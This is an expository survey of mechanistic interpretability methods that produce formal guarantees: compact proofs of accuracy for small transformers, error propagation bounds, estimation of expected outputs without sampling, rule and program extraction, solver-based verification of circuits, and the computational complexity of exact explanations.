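Someone who has explained how a model works writes a program, called a verifier, that reads the model's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy. A separate mathematical argument proves that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. This argument and a record of the program's run form the certificate. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) also give the verifier the explanation as an input. They require the bound to hold even if the explanation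 is false, though it may then be too low to be useful.

A verifier that always returns 0 is valid but uninformative. One that runs the model on every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but it takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation, so researchers judge explanations by how close the bound is and how much computation it takes.

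### Finding the largest of four numbers

Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. It scores each position, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of what the positions contain.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers. Each model has a single attention step and no ReLU layer. It scores the 64 possible answers, from 0 to 63, at the last position and outputs the one with the highest score. On average, the models are right for 99.92 per cent of sequences.

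Each score is a sum of contributions from separate paths through the model. Some weights determine how much attention each number receives, and others determine how an attended number changes the answers' scores. The last number also affects the scores directly, without attention. Multiplying the weights along each path gives a table that people can inspect.

The tables show how the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy them. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 whenever the number rises by one, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so 50 receives about 3.4 times as much weight as 49. A number that receives attention then raises its own score as an answer more than it raises any other number's score.

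Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the order of the numbers have very little effect. The harder sequences contain several numbers just below the largest. With one 50 and three 49s, for example, 50 receives only 53 per cent of the weight.

### From every sequence to every triple

The brute-force proof, which runs a model on every sequence, takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion.

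A much shorter proof relies on the fact that attention computes an average. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, we can ignore the order of the numbers and multiply each number's unnormalised attention weight by the lead that number gives a wrong answer over 50. The wrong answer can beat 50 only if the sum of these four products is zero or more.

The sums for the sequences 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30 have the same terms for 50 and 30 as the original sum, so the original sum is exactly halfway between them. If both are negative, the original sum must be negative too. Proving that the model answers 50 for the two simpler sequences therefore proves it for the original.

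The verifier only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of these. For each one, the verifier assumes whatever order makes the right answer least likely. This is called the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy on average. The verifier counts a sequence as wrong if it can't prove that the model gets it right, although the models get nearly all of these right too.

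The reduction in computation grows with sequence length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

### Assuming the worst

To reduce the computation further, a verifier has to check pairs of numbers instead of triples, which requires the explanation of how attention works. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so numbers well below the largest receive little weight. The verifier can treat these numbers as a group and assume that each has the worst effect any of them could have.

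Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, a form of patching in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most. The real values can't hurt accuracy more than these do, so the bound is valid.

The argument fails for sequences in which another number is too close to the largest, so the verifier counts them as wrong. If it did this for every sequence containing a number one to four below the largest, the bound could not exceed 77 per cent.

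Worst-case assumptions can also combine values that never occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the largest number and the last number, and the second depends on the largest number and one other. These are the possible values when the largest number is 40 or 50:

| Largest number | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 or 11 | 0 or 2 |
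| 50 | 0 or 1 | 10 or 14 |

The lead is always at least 10. But if the verifier finds the minimum of each part separately, it takes the first part from a sequence whose largest number is 50 and the second from one whose largest number is 40. It then gets only 0 + 0 = 0, which doesn't prove the answer right.

The mean-plus-difference trick removes most of this error. It splits the second part into its average for each largest number (1 for 40 and 12 for 50) and the deviation from that average. The first part plus the average is at least 10 + 1 = 11 for 40 and 0 + 12 = 12 for 50. The deviation is never below −2, so the lead is at least 11 − 2 = 9. Each step still involves only two numbers. The trick works well when the second part depends mostly on the largest number, and we can learn from the explanation in advance whether it does.

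The table below gives averages over the 151 models. Its last column, unexplained dimensionality, is how many numbers from the model are used in a proof without being explained. Brute force treats the model as a list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof needs only the tables for the separate paths, which contain 12,800 numbers. Gross and colleagues round both the amount of computation and the unexplained dimensionality to the nearest power of two.

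| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Every triple of numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Pairs, without the mean-plus-difference trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Pairs, with attention simplified to a rule about size | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with the rule's error bounded one matrix at a time | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

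For a given type of proof that used the rule about size, the bound tended to be higher for models that followed the rule more closely. This suggests the bound measures how faithful the explanation is. But across different types of proof, those that relied more on the explanation generally had lower bounds. Gross and colleagues compare this to compressing a file, where a smaller file usually loses more detail. A lower bound therefore doesn't mean an explanation is worse unless the proofs take about the same amount of computation.

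The researchers didn't manage to simplify the copying step in any of their proofs. The verifiers still multiply out the full table for it, and the researchers take this as a sign that they don't fully understand how the models copy. They also leave rounding errors to future work.

### Choosing between two explanations

Compact proofs have also helped to compare rival explanations of the same network. The network receives two permutations (reorderings) of five objects and outputs the permutation that results from combining them. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had studied such networks and described different algorithms. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this disagreement to argue that interpretability needs agreed criteria for choosing between explanations.

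Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure in the weights that both teams had missed. The network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each permutation rearranges these points. Neurons compare pairs of points. In an idealised version of the network, the score of a possible answer z for inputs x and y depends only on the combined permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place exactly when z is correct. This combination can take only 120 values, so the verifier can check the idealised network without going through all 14,400 input pairs.

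The verifier then has to prove a bound on how far the real network departs from the idealised one. Suppose the right answer's score is at least 5 higher than any other in the idealised network, and no score in the real network differs from its ideal value by more than 2. At worst, the right answer's score falls by 2 and a rival's rises by 2, so the right answer still leads by at least 1.

The resulting proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks. The researchers could not use the two earlier explanations to derive any useful bound with less computation than brute force. This favours the new explanation but doesn't refute the others, since someone might still find a better way to turn them into proofs. For the remaining 55 per cent, the explanation may be incomplete or the bound may be loose.

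Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare compact proofs with three other interpretability methods on criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They call compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the permutation study.

### A ReLU layer that computes an area

ReLU layers are harder to simplify, and the models that find the largest number have none. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. These models represent each number as a point on a circle. Averaging the two points gives a direction whose angle corresponds to half the sum, so the model has to double that angle. Earlier researchers had run the ReLU layer on every input and knew that it does the doubling, but they didn't know how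 it does this.

Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(s − t), for φ from −π to π

Here s is the angle for the true sum and t is the angle for a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when the two angles match, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

Each neuron adds one thin rectangle to this area. The neuron's input weights determine its value of φ, and its output weights contain an angle almost exactly twice as large, as the formula requires. For one group of neurons in the main model, the gaps between neighbouring values of φ averaged 0.054. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the area of a rectangle this wide is off by at most 0.0015 if its height matches the curve at the rectangle's midpoint.

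Adding up these limits bounds the error for every input without running the model on any of them. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, while the number of possible inputs grows with the square of the number of different values the model can add. The bound proves that the layer's error is smaller than the typical size of the integral, enough to show that the explanation captures something real, but it does not prove how accurate the whole model is. The researchers found that the same explanation applied to another 150 transformers.

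### How small errors multiply

An explanation is usually only approximately true, so a proof has to bound what the explanation leaves out. In the models that find the largest number, the attention table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from these matrices in one model and examined the remainder. When they multiplied it out, the entries within any row differed by less than 1.85, which was too little to matter.

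A proof that avoids this multiplication has to bound each matrix separately and multiply the bounds. This raises the limit on the error from 1.85 to 43 with one measure of matrix size, and to 2,732 with a measure that is quicker to compute. The attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so an error of 43 could hide the difference in score between two numbers that are six apart. An error of 2,732 is about six times the whole range of scores for the numbers 0 to 63. The researchers reduced the limit to 5.67 by multiplying out some of the matrices and comparing the entries within each row.

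Separate bounds are so loose because they don't account for one step cancelling another. Suppose one step triples horizontal distances and divides vertical distances by three, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave everything unchanged, but each step on its own can triple some distance, so multiplying the separate bounds gives a factor of nine.

The problem gets worse with depth. If a layer can magnify an incoming error by at most K, then

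error after the layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (error from approximating the layer)

With K = 3 and an approximation error of 0.01 per layer, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 295. The real errors may mostly cancel, but the proof has to include the reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. Splitting the inputs into smaller regions, as network verifiers do, would bring back the case-by-case checking that the explanation was supposed to replace.

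*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the inequality above to a language model. A crosscoder is a separate model trained to describe the activations in many layers at once, using a few features from a shared list. Before this paper, researchers wrote a new proof by hand for each model and task. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

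To keep the proof short, the verifier applies each layer to one feature at a time, which introduces another error. If one feature contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1. Processing the features separately gives ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2. The paper uses the size of this error to measure how strongly features interact.

The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. On average, the strongest feature for each neuron accounted for only 30 per cent of the total size of all features' contributions to it. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still described the activations almost as accurately. With a somewhat stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron in one layer preserved 63 per cent of the performance recovered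 by the full description, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

Some layers now have nontrivial bounds, but the whole model doesn't. The paper gives explicit error terms only for the ReLU-type layers, along with a first attempt at one for attention. Its main practical result so far is the measure of interactions, which researchers can also use to group related features.

### Estimating without a worst case

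Another approach is to give up the guarantee and settle for an estimate. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. In the worst case they add up to 10, but if they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule out that case, but when estimating, we can assume the errors are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

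The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is developing methods of this kind. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims for an algorithm that uses an explanation of a model to estimate the model's average behaviour. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation. People don't have to understand the explanation, as long as the algorithm can use it.

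In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for some untrained networks with fully connected layers and random weights. The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

The method computes how the weights transform the distribution of inputs, layer by layer. For example, if a ReLU's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives its average output as about 0.40. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs with random weights, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve and the calculation can continue.

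The method improves the approximation by tracking quantities called cumulants. The first two are the means and the covariances, which describe how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve and involve three or more neurons at a time. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the researchers proved that the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer and the same number of operations, the mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did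 worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

The method is particularly useful for rare events. A sample of 5,695 inputs will usually miss an output that occurs once in 500,000 runs. With about the same computation, the method estimated such low probabilities with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. ARC hopes such estimates could eventually help train models to avoid dangerous behaviour that is too rare to show up during ordinary training.

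An estimate can be too high. The theorem limits the average error over random networks but doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular one, and somebody could choose weights that make the estimate badly wrong. A compact proof's guarantee of 70 per cent accuracy is far below the true accuracy of the models in the table, but it can't be too high.

The result also doesn't extend to trained networks. Training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three neurons are each on or off, the first two behave like independent coin flips, and the third is their XOR. Every pair is then uncorrelated, although any two neurons determine the third. An algorithm that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent.

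In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC suggests giving the algorithm advice about which of these relationships to track and updating the advice after each training step. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder. In the paper's only training experiment, the researchers used their estimates to train a network with layers of eight neurons to imitate a random one with layers of 16. This method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

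The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained models for testing such methods. One has only 432 parameters, and ARC says a method that matched the accuracy of sampling on it would be a major research breakthrough.

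## Small rules and programs that stand in for a network

To write a compact proof, someone must first work out how the network operates. Rule learning can automate part of that work by using the network's internal activations as features and its outputs as labels to learn a small rule that imitates the network. An exact search can show whether a smaller rule would work, and a solver can look for inputs on which the rule and the network disagree.

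### The best few neurons for a concept

An early version of this idea used human concepts as labels. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) restricted probes to at most k neurons to find which neurons carry a concept. The study tested over 100 concepts on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

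Choosing the best k neurons for a probe is NP-hard. Researchers usually rank neurons by scoring each one separately and take the top k, but if the resulting probe is poor, they can't tell whether the neurons lack the information or the ranking missed the right ones. Optimal sparse probing removes this doubt for small k by proving that no other set of k candidates gives a better probe.

It does this with cutting planes. Training the best probe on one set of neurons also gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. Suppose there are three neurons and the probe can use only one (k = 1). The first has a loss of 0.40, and the resulting bounds are 0.20 for the second and 0.35 for the third. The program tries the second neuron next and finds a loss of 0.30. The third neuron's loss is at least 0.35, so the second is optimal. With larger sets, an integer program combines the bounds and proposes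 the next set to try.

To save time, the program first discards most neurons. It keeps those whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the concept, and the proof covers only these. This filter can exclude the best set of neurons. Suppose neuron A outputs c + n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is an unrelated signal that is 0 or 1 equally often. Neuron B outputs n. A alone correctly identifies whether the concept is present 75 per cent of the time, while A − B does so every time. But B has the same average activation with and without the concept, so the filter would drop it.

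*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) applied the method to the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The candidates were features from a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single layer, instead of neurons. The filter kept 50 of 5,120 features, which reduced the number of possible sets of eight from about 10²⁵ to 537 million. Each search was limited to 60 seconds, and the program used the best set found by then, so some of the sets may not have been proven optimal.

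Baker then used the selected features to remove 20 kinds of object from generated images. The score averages the share of images that lost the target object and the share of other images that kept their objects. When the removal strength was chosen automatically, optimal sparse probing and two selection methods that need less computation all scored about 0.83. When it was tuned on generated images, optimal sparse probing scored 0.80 and the other two scored 0.85 and 0.91. The best features for detecting an object are therefore not necessarily the best for removing it, and the certificate covers only detection.

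### Rules made of named variables

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, separately for six yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or sarcasm. Their program, J-Miner, uses each classifier's decisions as labels and looks for a short rule that reproduces them.

J-Miner first turns activations into named variables. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer affects the final layer and scores every word in the vocabulary accordingly. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words at each position in the text, for each layer from the middle of the network onwards. The variable "cash" is on for a text if "cash" is among the three words at any of these positions and layers. J-Miner excludes words that name the task or its labels, such as "spam", and any variable that is on in fewer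 than 3 per cent of the texts.

It then ranks the remaining variables by how much more often they are on for one decision than for the other, and fits a weighted sum of the top k. In one example, a sentiment classifier receives the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The variable "amazing" is on because of "soooo" and counts towards a positive decision, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it, so the rule labels the text negative, as the classifier does.

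As the example shows, a variable can be on when its name does not appear in the text. On average, the name appeared in only 9.8 per cent of cases where the variable was on. The name labels an internal reading and may be a poor guide to what triggers it.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule and the classifier agree. On new texts, it averaged 76.7 per cent for rules based on one internal variable and 88.8 per cent for rules based on 16. Rules based on 16 words from the text averaged 71.7 per cent. The internal variables also carry some information about the classifier's mistakes. On 281 new texts that the classifiers got wrong, the rules based on internal variables made the same mistake 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for the word-based rules.

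### The smallest number of variables

Any rule that reaches 90 per cent fidelity gives an upper bound on the number of variables needed. If a rule with three variables reaches 90 per cent, the minimum is at most three. To prove that two are not enough, J-Miner has to rule out every pair of variables.

It can do this by counting. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations, and the best rule predicts the classifier's more common decision for each. Suppose a spam classifier has made these decisions on 100 messages:

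| Variables that are on | Decision: spam | Decision: not spam |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 45 |
| "Click" only | 10 | 5 |
| "Cash" only | 12 | 3 |
| Both | 20 | 0 |

The best rule predicts spam unless both variables are off. It matches 45 + 10 + 12 + 20 = 87 decisions, so no rule based on these two variables can reach 90 per cent. Weighted sums can't express XOR or its opposite. If the most common decisions for each combination of the variables form one of these patterns, the program reverses the prediction that loses the fewest matches.

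The search must also account for the rare variables that J-Miner left out. A variable that is on in fewer than 3 per cent of texts can't change more than 3 per cent of a rule's predictions. For the formality task, the best pair of common variables reached 89.8 per cent and the best single variable 85.3 per cent. Adding a rare variable to a single common one could therefore give at most 88.3 per cent. No pair reaches 90 per cent. J-Miner had found a three-variable rule that does, so the minimum is three variables.

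The table shows the percentage of the classifier's decisions that the rules reproduced. The first two columns of figures are for the best possible rules on the texts used to construct them, and the last three are for J-Miner's rules on new texts.

| Task | Best with 1 | Best with 2 | Fewest variables for 90% | New texts, 1 | New texts, 2 | New texts, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 96.7 | 97.7 | 1 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
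| Toxicity | 83.2 | 90.5 | 2 | 77.8 | 86.0 | 90.5 |
| Formality | 85.3 | 89.8 | 3 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | 77.7 | 82.3 | At least 3 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment | 72.2 | 78.8 | At least 3 | 69.8 | 75.8 | 84.3 |
| Sarcasm | 62.9 | 67.6 | At least 3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 75.0 |

These minimums are exact, but only for the variables J-Miner could choose from, rules that are weighted sums, and the texts used to build the rules. On new texts, the two-variable rule for toxicity falls to 86 per cent. For formality, the best pair missed the target by about five texts out of 2,400, so a slightly different sample could have given a minimum of two. Allowing XOR or variables named after the labels might also lower the minimums.

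A different way of reading the activations would need its own proof. Gao and colleagues compared two on four tasks, where rules with 16 sparse-autoencoder features had an average fidelity of 91.7 per cent, slightly above the 89.9 per cent for the Jacobian lens. The minimum number of variables therefore depends partly on the lens, and it doesn't show that the classifier itself decides using one, two or three internal quantities.

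### Programs that pass every sampled test

A rule with 90 per cent fidelity is known to be wrong on some inputs, but even a program that has passed every test may be wrong. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, studied Transformer Programs, which are small transformers whose components can only look up, copy or count values. Training gradually forces each component to make definite choices, so the finished network can be written out as Python code that is meant to be the network itself in readable form.

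One task was to replace every number in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. A program answered every sequence in its test sample correctly, but a solver found that it fails on seven 4s in a row. It counts the seven 4s correctly but outputs six. No training example required the answer seven, so seven was missing from the list of possible outputs.

The researchers ran another model with the same design on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven numbers from 0 to 5. It failed on 42 of them, about one in 8,000, and each of those 42 contained a number that occurred six or seven times. The researchers then added training examples in which a number occurred many times and trained five new models, all of which got every sequence right.

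The table gives results for six tasks after the researchers had tried to improve training. "Complete answers" are those with every position correct.

| Task | Complete answers correct in the sample | Result of checking further |
|---|---|---|
| Count occurrences | 100% | Correct for all sequences of up to seven numbers |
| Sort | 100% | Correct for all sequences of up to six numbers |
| Count the values that occur equally often | 100% | Correct for all sequences of up to seven numbers |
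| Reverse the order | 99.8% | Fails on a sequence of three numbers |
| Match one type of bracket | 98.6% | Fails on a sequence of 15 brackets |
| Add two numbers | 76.3% | Fails on two one-digit numbers |

These are the best models for each task. Only one of the five sorting models passed the full check, and some models for the third task got as little as 32 per cent of answers right. For that task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check sequences of six numbers and a start marker. It didn't finish within eight hours for seven numbers, so the researchers ran the program on every sequence of that length instead.

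A program can also differ sharply from the network it came from. Partway through training, when its components could still mix several choices, one addition network got 90.5 per cent of its answers right, but the program extracted from it got 14.2 per cent right.

### Proofs for inputs of any length

All of these checks cover sequences only up to a fixed length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) proves claims about sequences of any length, for programs written in C-RASP, a small language based on counting. Theoretical work suggests that the tasks C-RASP can express are the ones transformers can learn on short inputs and still perform on longer ones.

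For example, a C-RASP program that recognises correctly nested brackets counts the opening and closing brackets from left to right. It accepts a sequence if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

Such counts change by a fixed rule at each step, which makes proofs by induction possible. For example, two programs might read sequences of a's and b's and be meant to accept only those with no b's. One checks that the number of b's is zero, and the other that the number of a's equals the length. At the start, the number of a's plus the number of b's equals the length, and each new letter adds one to both sides. The two conditions are therefore equivalent at every length.

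The researchers translate pairs of programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems. They then run Kind 2, an existing tool that either proves the two programs equivalent or returns a sequence on which they differ. No method can decide equivalence for every pair, so Kind 2 sometimes runs without returning an answer.

A random search for smaller versions of known programs proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and Kind 2 compares it with the original. If the two differ, the counterexample becomes a new example and the search continues. This succeeded for 15 of 18 test languages within five minutes each. For nested brackets, learning from 1,000 examples alone had produced a program 99.5 per cent accurate on test data. The search with counterexamples took 21 rounds and just over a minute to find one provably equivalent to the original.

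A proof that a program is equivalent to a reference program guarantees correctness only if the reference is itself correct. The paper describes one language as the sequences with at least as many a's as b's, but the program printed for it accepts sequences with at most as many a's as b's. A program proved equivalent to the printed one would be wrong for the stated task.

### A verified circuit in a rebuilt language model

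The programs of Jiang and colleagues don't come from a trained network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) starts with a network and changes it until a solver can verify part of it. The network's task is to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one.

In a model with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs, a circuit with three connections passed four kinds of proof:

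- It makes the same choice as a short reference program on every input.
- Changes to the text that should be irrelevant don't affect the choice.
- Each connection is necessary for at least one input.
- Small changes to the activations before the final step don't affect the choice.

The same approach failed on a model the size of GPT-2 small because attention multiplies activations together and the resulting formulas were too hard for the solver. Searching for small circuits by experiment also fell short. A quotation circuit with 17 connections got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that got all 512 right kept every one of the model's 144 attention heads.

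Somani therefore rebuilt the model by removing its normalisation steps, which divide activations by a measure of their spread, and replacing selected attention heads with short programs that choose positions by their word and location. When he retrained the whole model, it learned to bypass these programs. He then trained only the weights that carry information into and out of the programs and froze the rest, so that training could not create a new bypass.

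The final circuit goes from the input words through the first fully connected layer and one program head to the output. All four properties hold on 1,280 listed prompts, and the whole check took 67 seconds. For the first property, running the circuit on every prompt would have been enough. The last one covers infinitely many cases, but because the final step is linear, a simple formula settles it:

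largest safe change = (lead of the correct mark) / (sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights)

With a lead of 0.6 and a sum of 40, for example, every activation could change by just under 0.015. The smallest safe change among the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515. The proofs use exact fractions, so they don't cover rounding when the model runs. The solver also found a counterexample outside the listed prompts.

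Somani also tested explanations of unmodified quotation and bracket circuits from an earlier study. For each circuit, he trained a small ReLU network to imitate it and compared that network with a proposed program. Both programs agreed with all the example data. The solver proved the bracket program correct on its whole domain but found a three-symbol input that refuted the quotation program.

### A correct stand-in can work differently

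If a stand-in and a network agree on every input in a domain, anything proved about the stand-in's outputs there is also true of the network's, however the network computes them. Much less carries over when they agree on only some inputs. For example, a rule might agree with a spam classifier on 90 per cent of messages. If the rule flags 30 per cent of messages as spam, the classifier flags between 20 and 40 per cent. But a proof that the rule never flags messages from hospitals doesn't show that the classifier never does, because those messages could all be among the 10 per cent on which the two disagree.

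Even when a program agrees perfectly with a network, claims about the program's mechanism don't carry over to the network. The program head is essential in Somani's verified circuit, which gets only half the prompts right without it. But removing the corresponding attention head and a second one from the original model still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. The original model already had a backup route, as does the GPT-2 circuit for naming recipients.

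Some evidence links J-Miner's rules to the classifier's mechanism. Gao and colleagues deleted the words that had turned on the most influential variable in a rule and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did so 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted random words. In one comment that a classifier had labeled toxic, deleting "dark" and "shameless" turned off the variable "hate" and reversed the decision. Deleting a word usually changes several variables, so the test can't isolate the effect of one.

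Another of their experiments shows that rules can imitate a classifier more closely while reflecting its internal state less accurately. They trained a separate network with 33 million parameters to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rules could run without the classifier. Average fidelity rose from 88.8 to 91.1 per cent, even though all 16 predicted variables matched the real ones on only 18 per cent of texts. When the training also rewarded agreement with the classifier's decisions, fidelity rose to 93.3 per cent but the variables became less accurate, because the errors tended to push the rule towards the classifier's answer.

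Mechanism matters less if the stand-in replaces the network, because the proof then applies to the system in use. Somani's rebuilt model and the retrained counting models work this way. J-Miner's 16-variable rule is readable, but the network that supplies its variables is not.

Even when code reproduces a network exactly, people may not understand it. One of the Transformer Programs ranks numbers by how often they occur, using over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace why it gave particular wrong answers but did not recover the whole algorithm.

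## Where exact methods stop scaling

Exact methods have several separate limits. A problem may have too many cases for any known program to settle them all, or loose bounds may force a search to examine cases that tighter bounds would rule out. The computation may also not fit in memory, and some claims have no exact statement to prove.

### Hardness in the worst case

Complexity theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem's hardest cases grows with the problem's size, though ordinary cases may be much easier. If a problem is NP-complete, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm quickly finds one in every case. If it is coNP-complete, a counterexample is quick to check, but proving that there is none can take extremely long. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems combine the two, since solving them means finding a choice, such as a set of features, for which no counterexample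 exists. Solving a #P-complete problem means counting solutions.

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some decision tree can identify every object in a set within a given average number of yes-or-no questions. The amount of computation exact tree learners need depends mainly on the tree's depth. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 1.3 million possible sets of three answers and 63 million possible sets of four. For a fixed depth, the number of sets grows only as a power of the number of features, so the problem is tractable in theory for shallow trees.

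Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a region makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks, as the SAT ReLU problems in the verification competition do. In a simple version, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each condition in the formula becomes a ReLU term. For example, "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if inputs of 0 or 1 break the condition and 0 if they satisfy it. To rule out fractions, we add ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which is zero exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula. Proving that the output is always positive therefore proves that the formula has no solution.

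The cost of exact verification depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons. Small regions and suitable training keep that number low. Having few inputs also helps. A layer of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ on/off combinations, but if it receives only five inputs, at most 2.4 million of them can occur.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, determined how hard it is to explain single predictions of models with yes-or-no features. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the results to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most as a power of the problem's size:

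| Model | Is this set of features sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Can changing at most k features change the prediction? | How many combinations of the free features give a yes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Fast | Fast | #P-complete |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-complete | Fast | Fast |
| Ensemble of trees or linear models | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |
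| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |

Greedy deletion finds a minimal explanation, meaning one from which no feature can be removed. This avoids the harder problem of finding the smallest explanation, but each check on a network is still coNP-complete.

The difficulty of explaining an ensemble of trees exactly depends more on the number of trees than on their size. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, one can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with eight leaves each have 512 combinations, while 100 such trees have about 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues prove that several kinds of explanation are fast to compute when there are few trees, but that two linear models are enough to make the problem hard. Two linear conditions can force a sum to equal exactly 100 by requiring it to be at least 100 and at most 100.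 Deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

Hadad and colleagues cite *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), which studies fully connected networks. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves the output is NP-hard even for a single input, and the number of possible circuits doubles with each component. Many such problems stay hard even when the network's dimensions are limited or an approximate answer is enough. Weaker requirements, such as quasi-minimality, need far fewer checks.

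Proving that a model is unnecessarily complex is hard too. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when an input can be removed without changing any of a system's decisions. If a compact logical circuit computes the decisions and every combination of yes-or-no inputs can occur, checking whether a given input can be removed is coNP-complete. If some combinations can't occur, there may be several minimal sets of inputs that preserve the decisions. For example, when two sensors always agree, either can be removed but not both. Deciding whether a set of at most a given size preserves all the decisions is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

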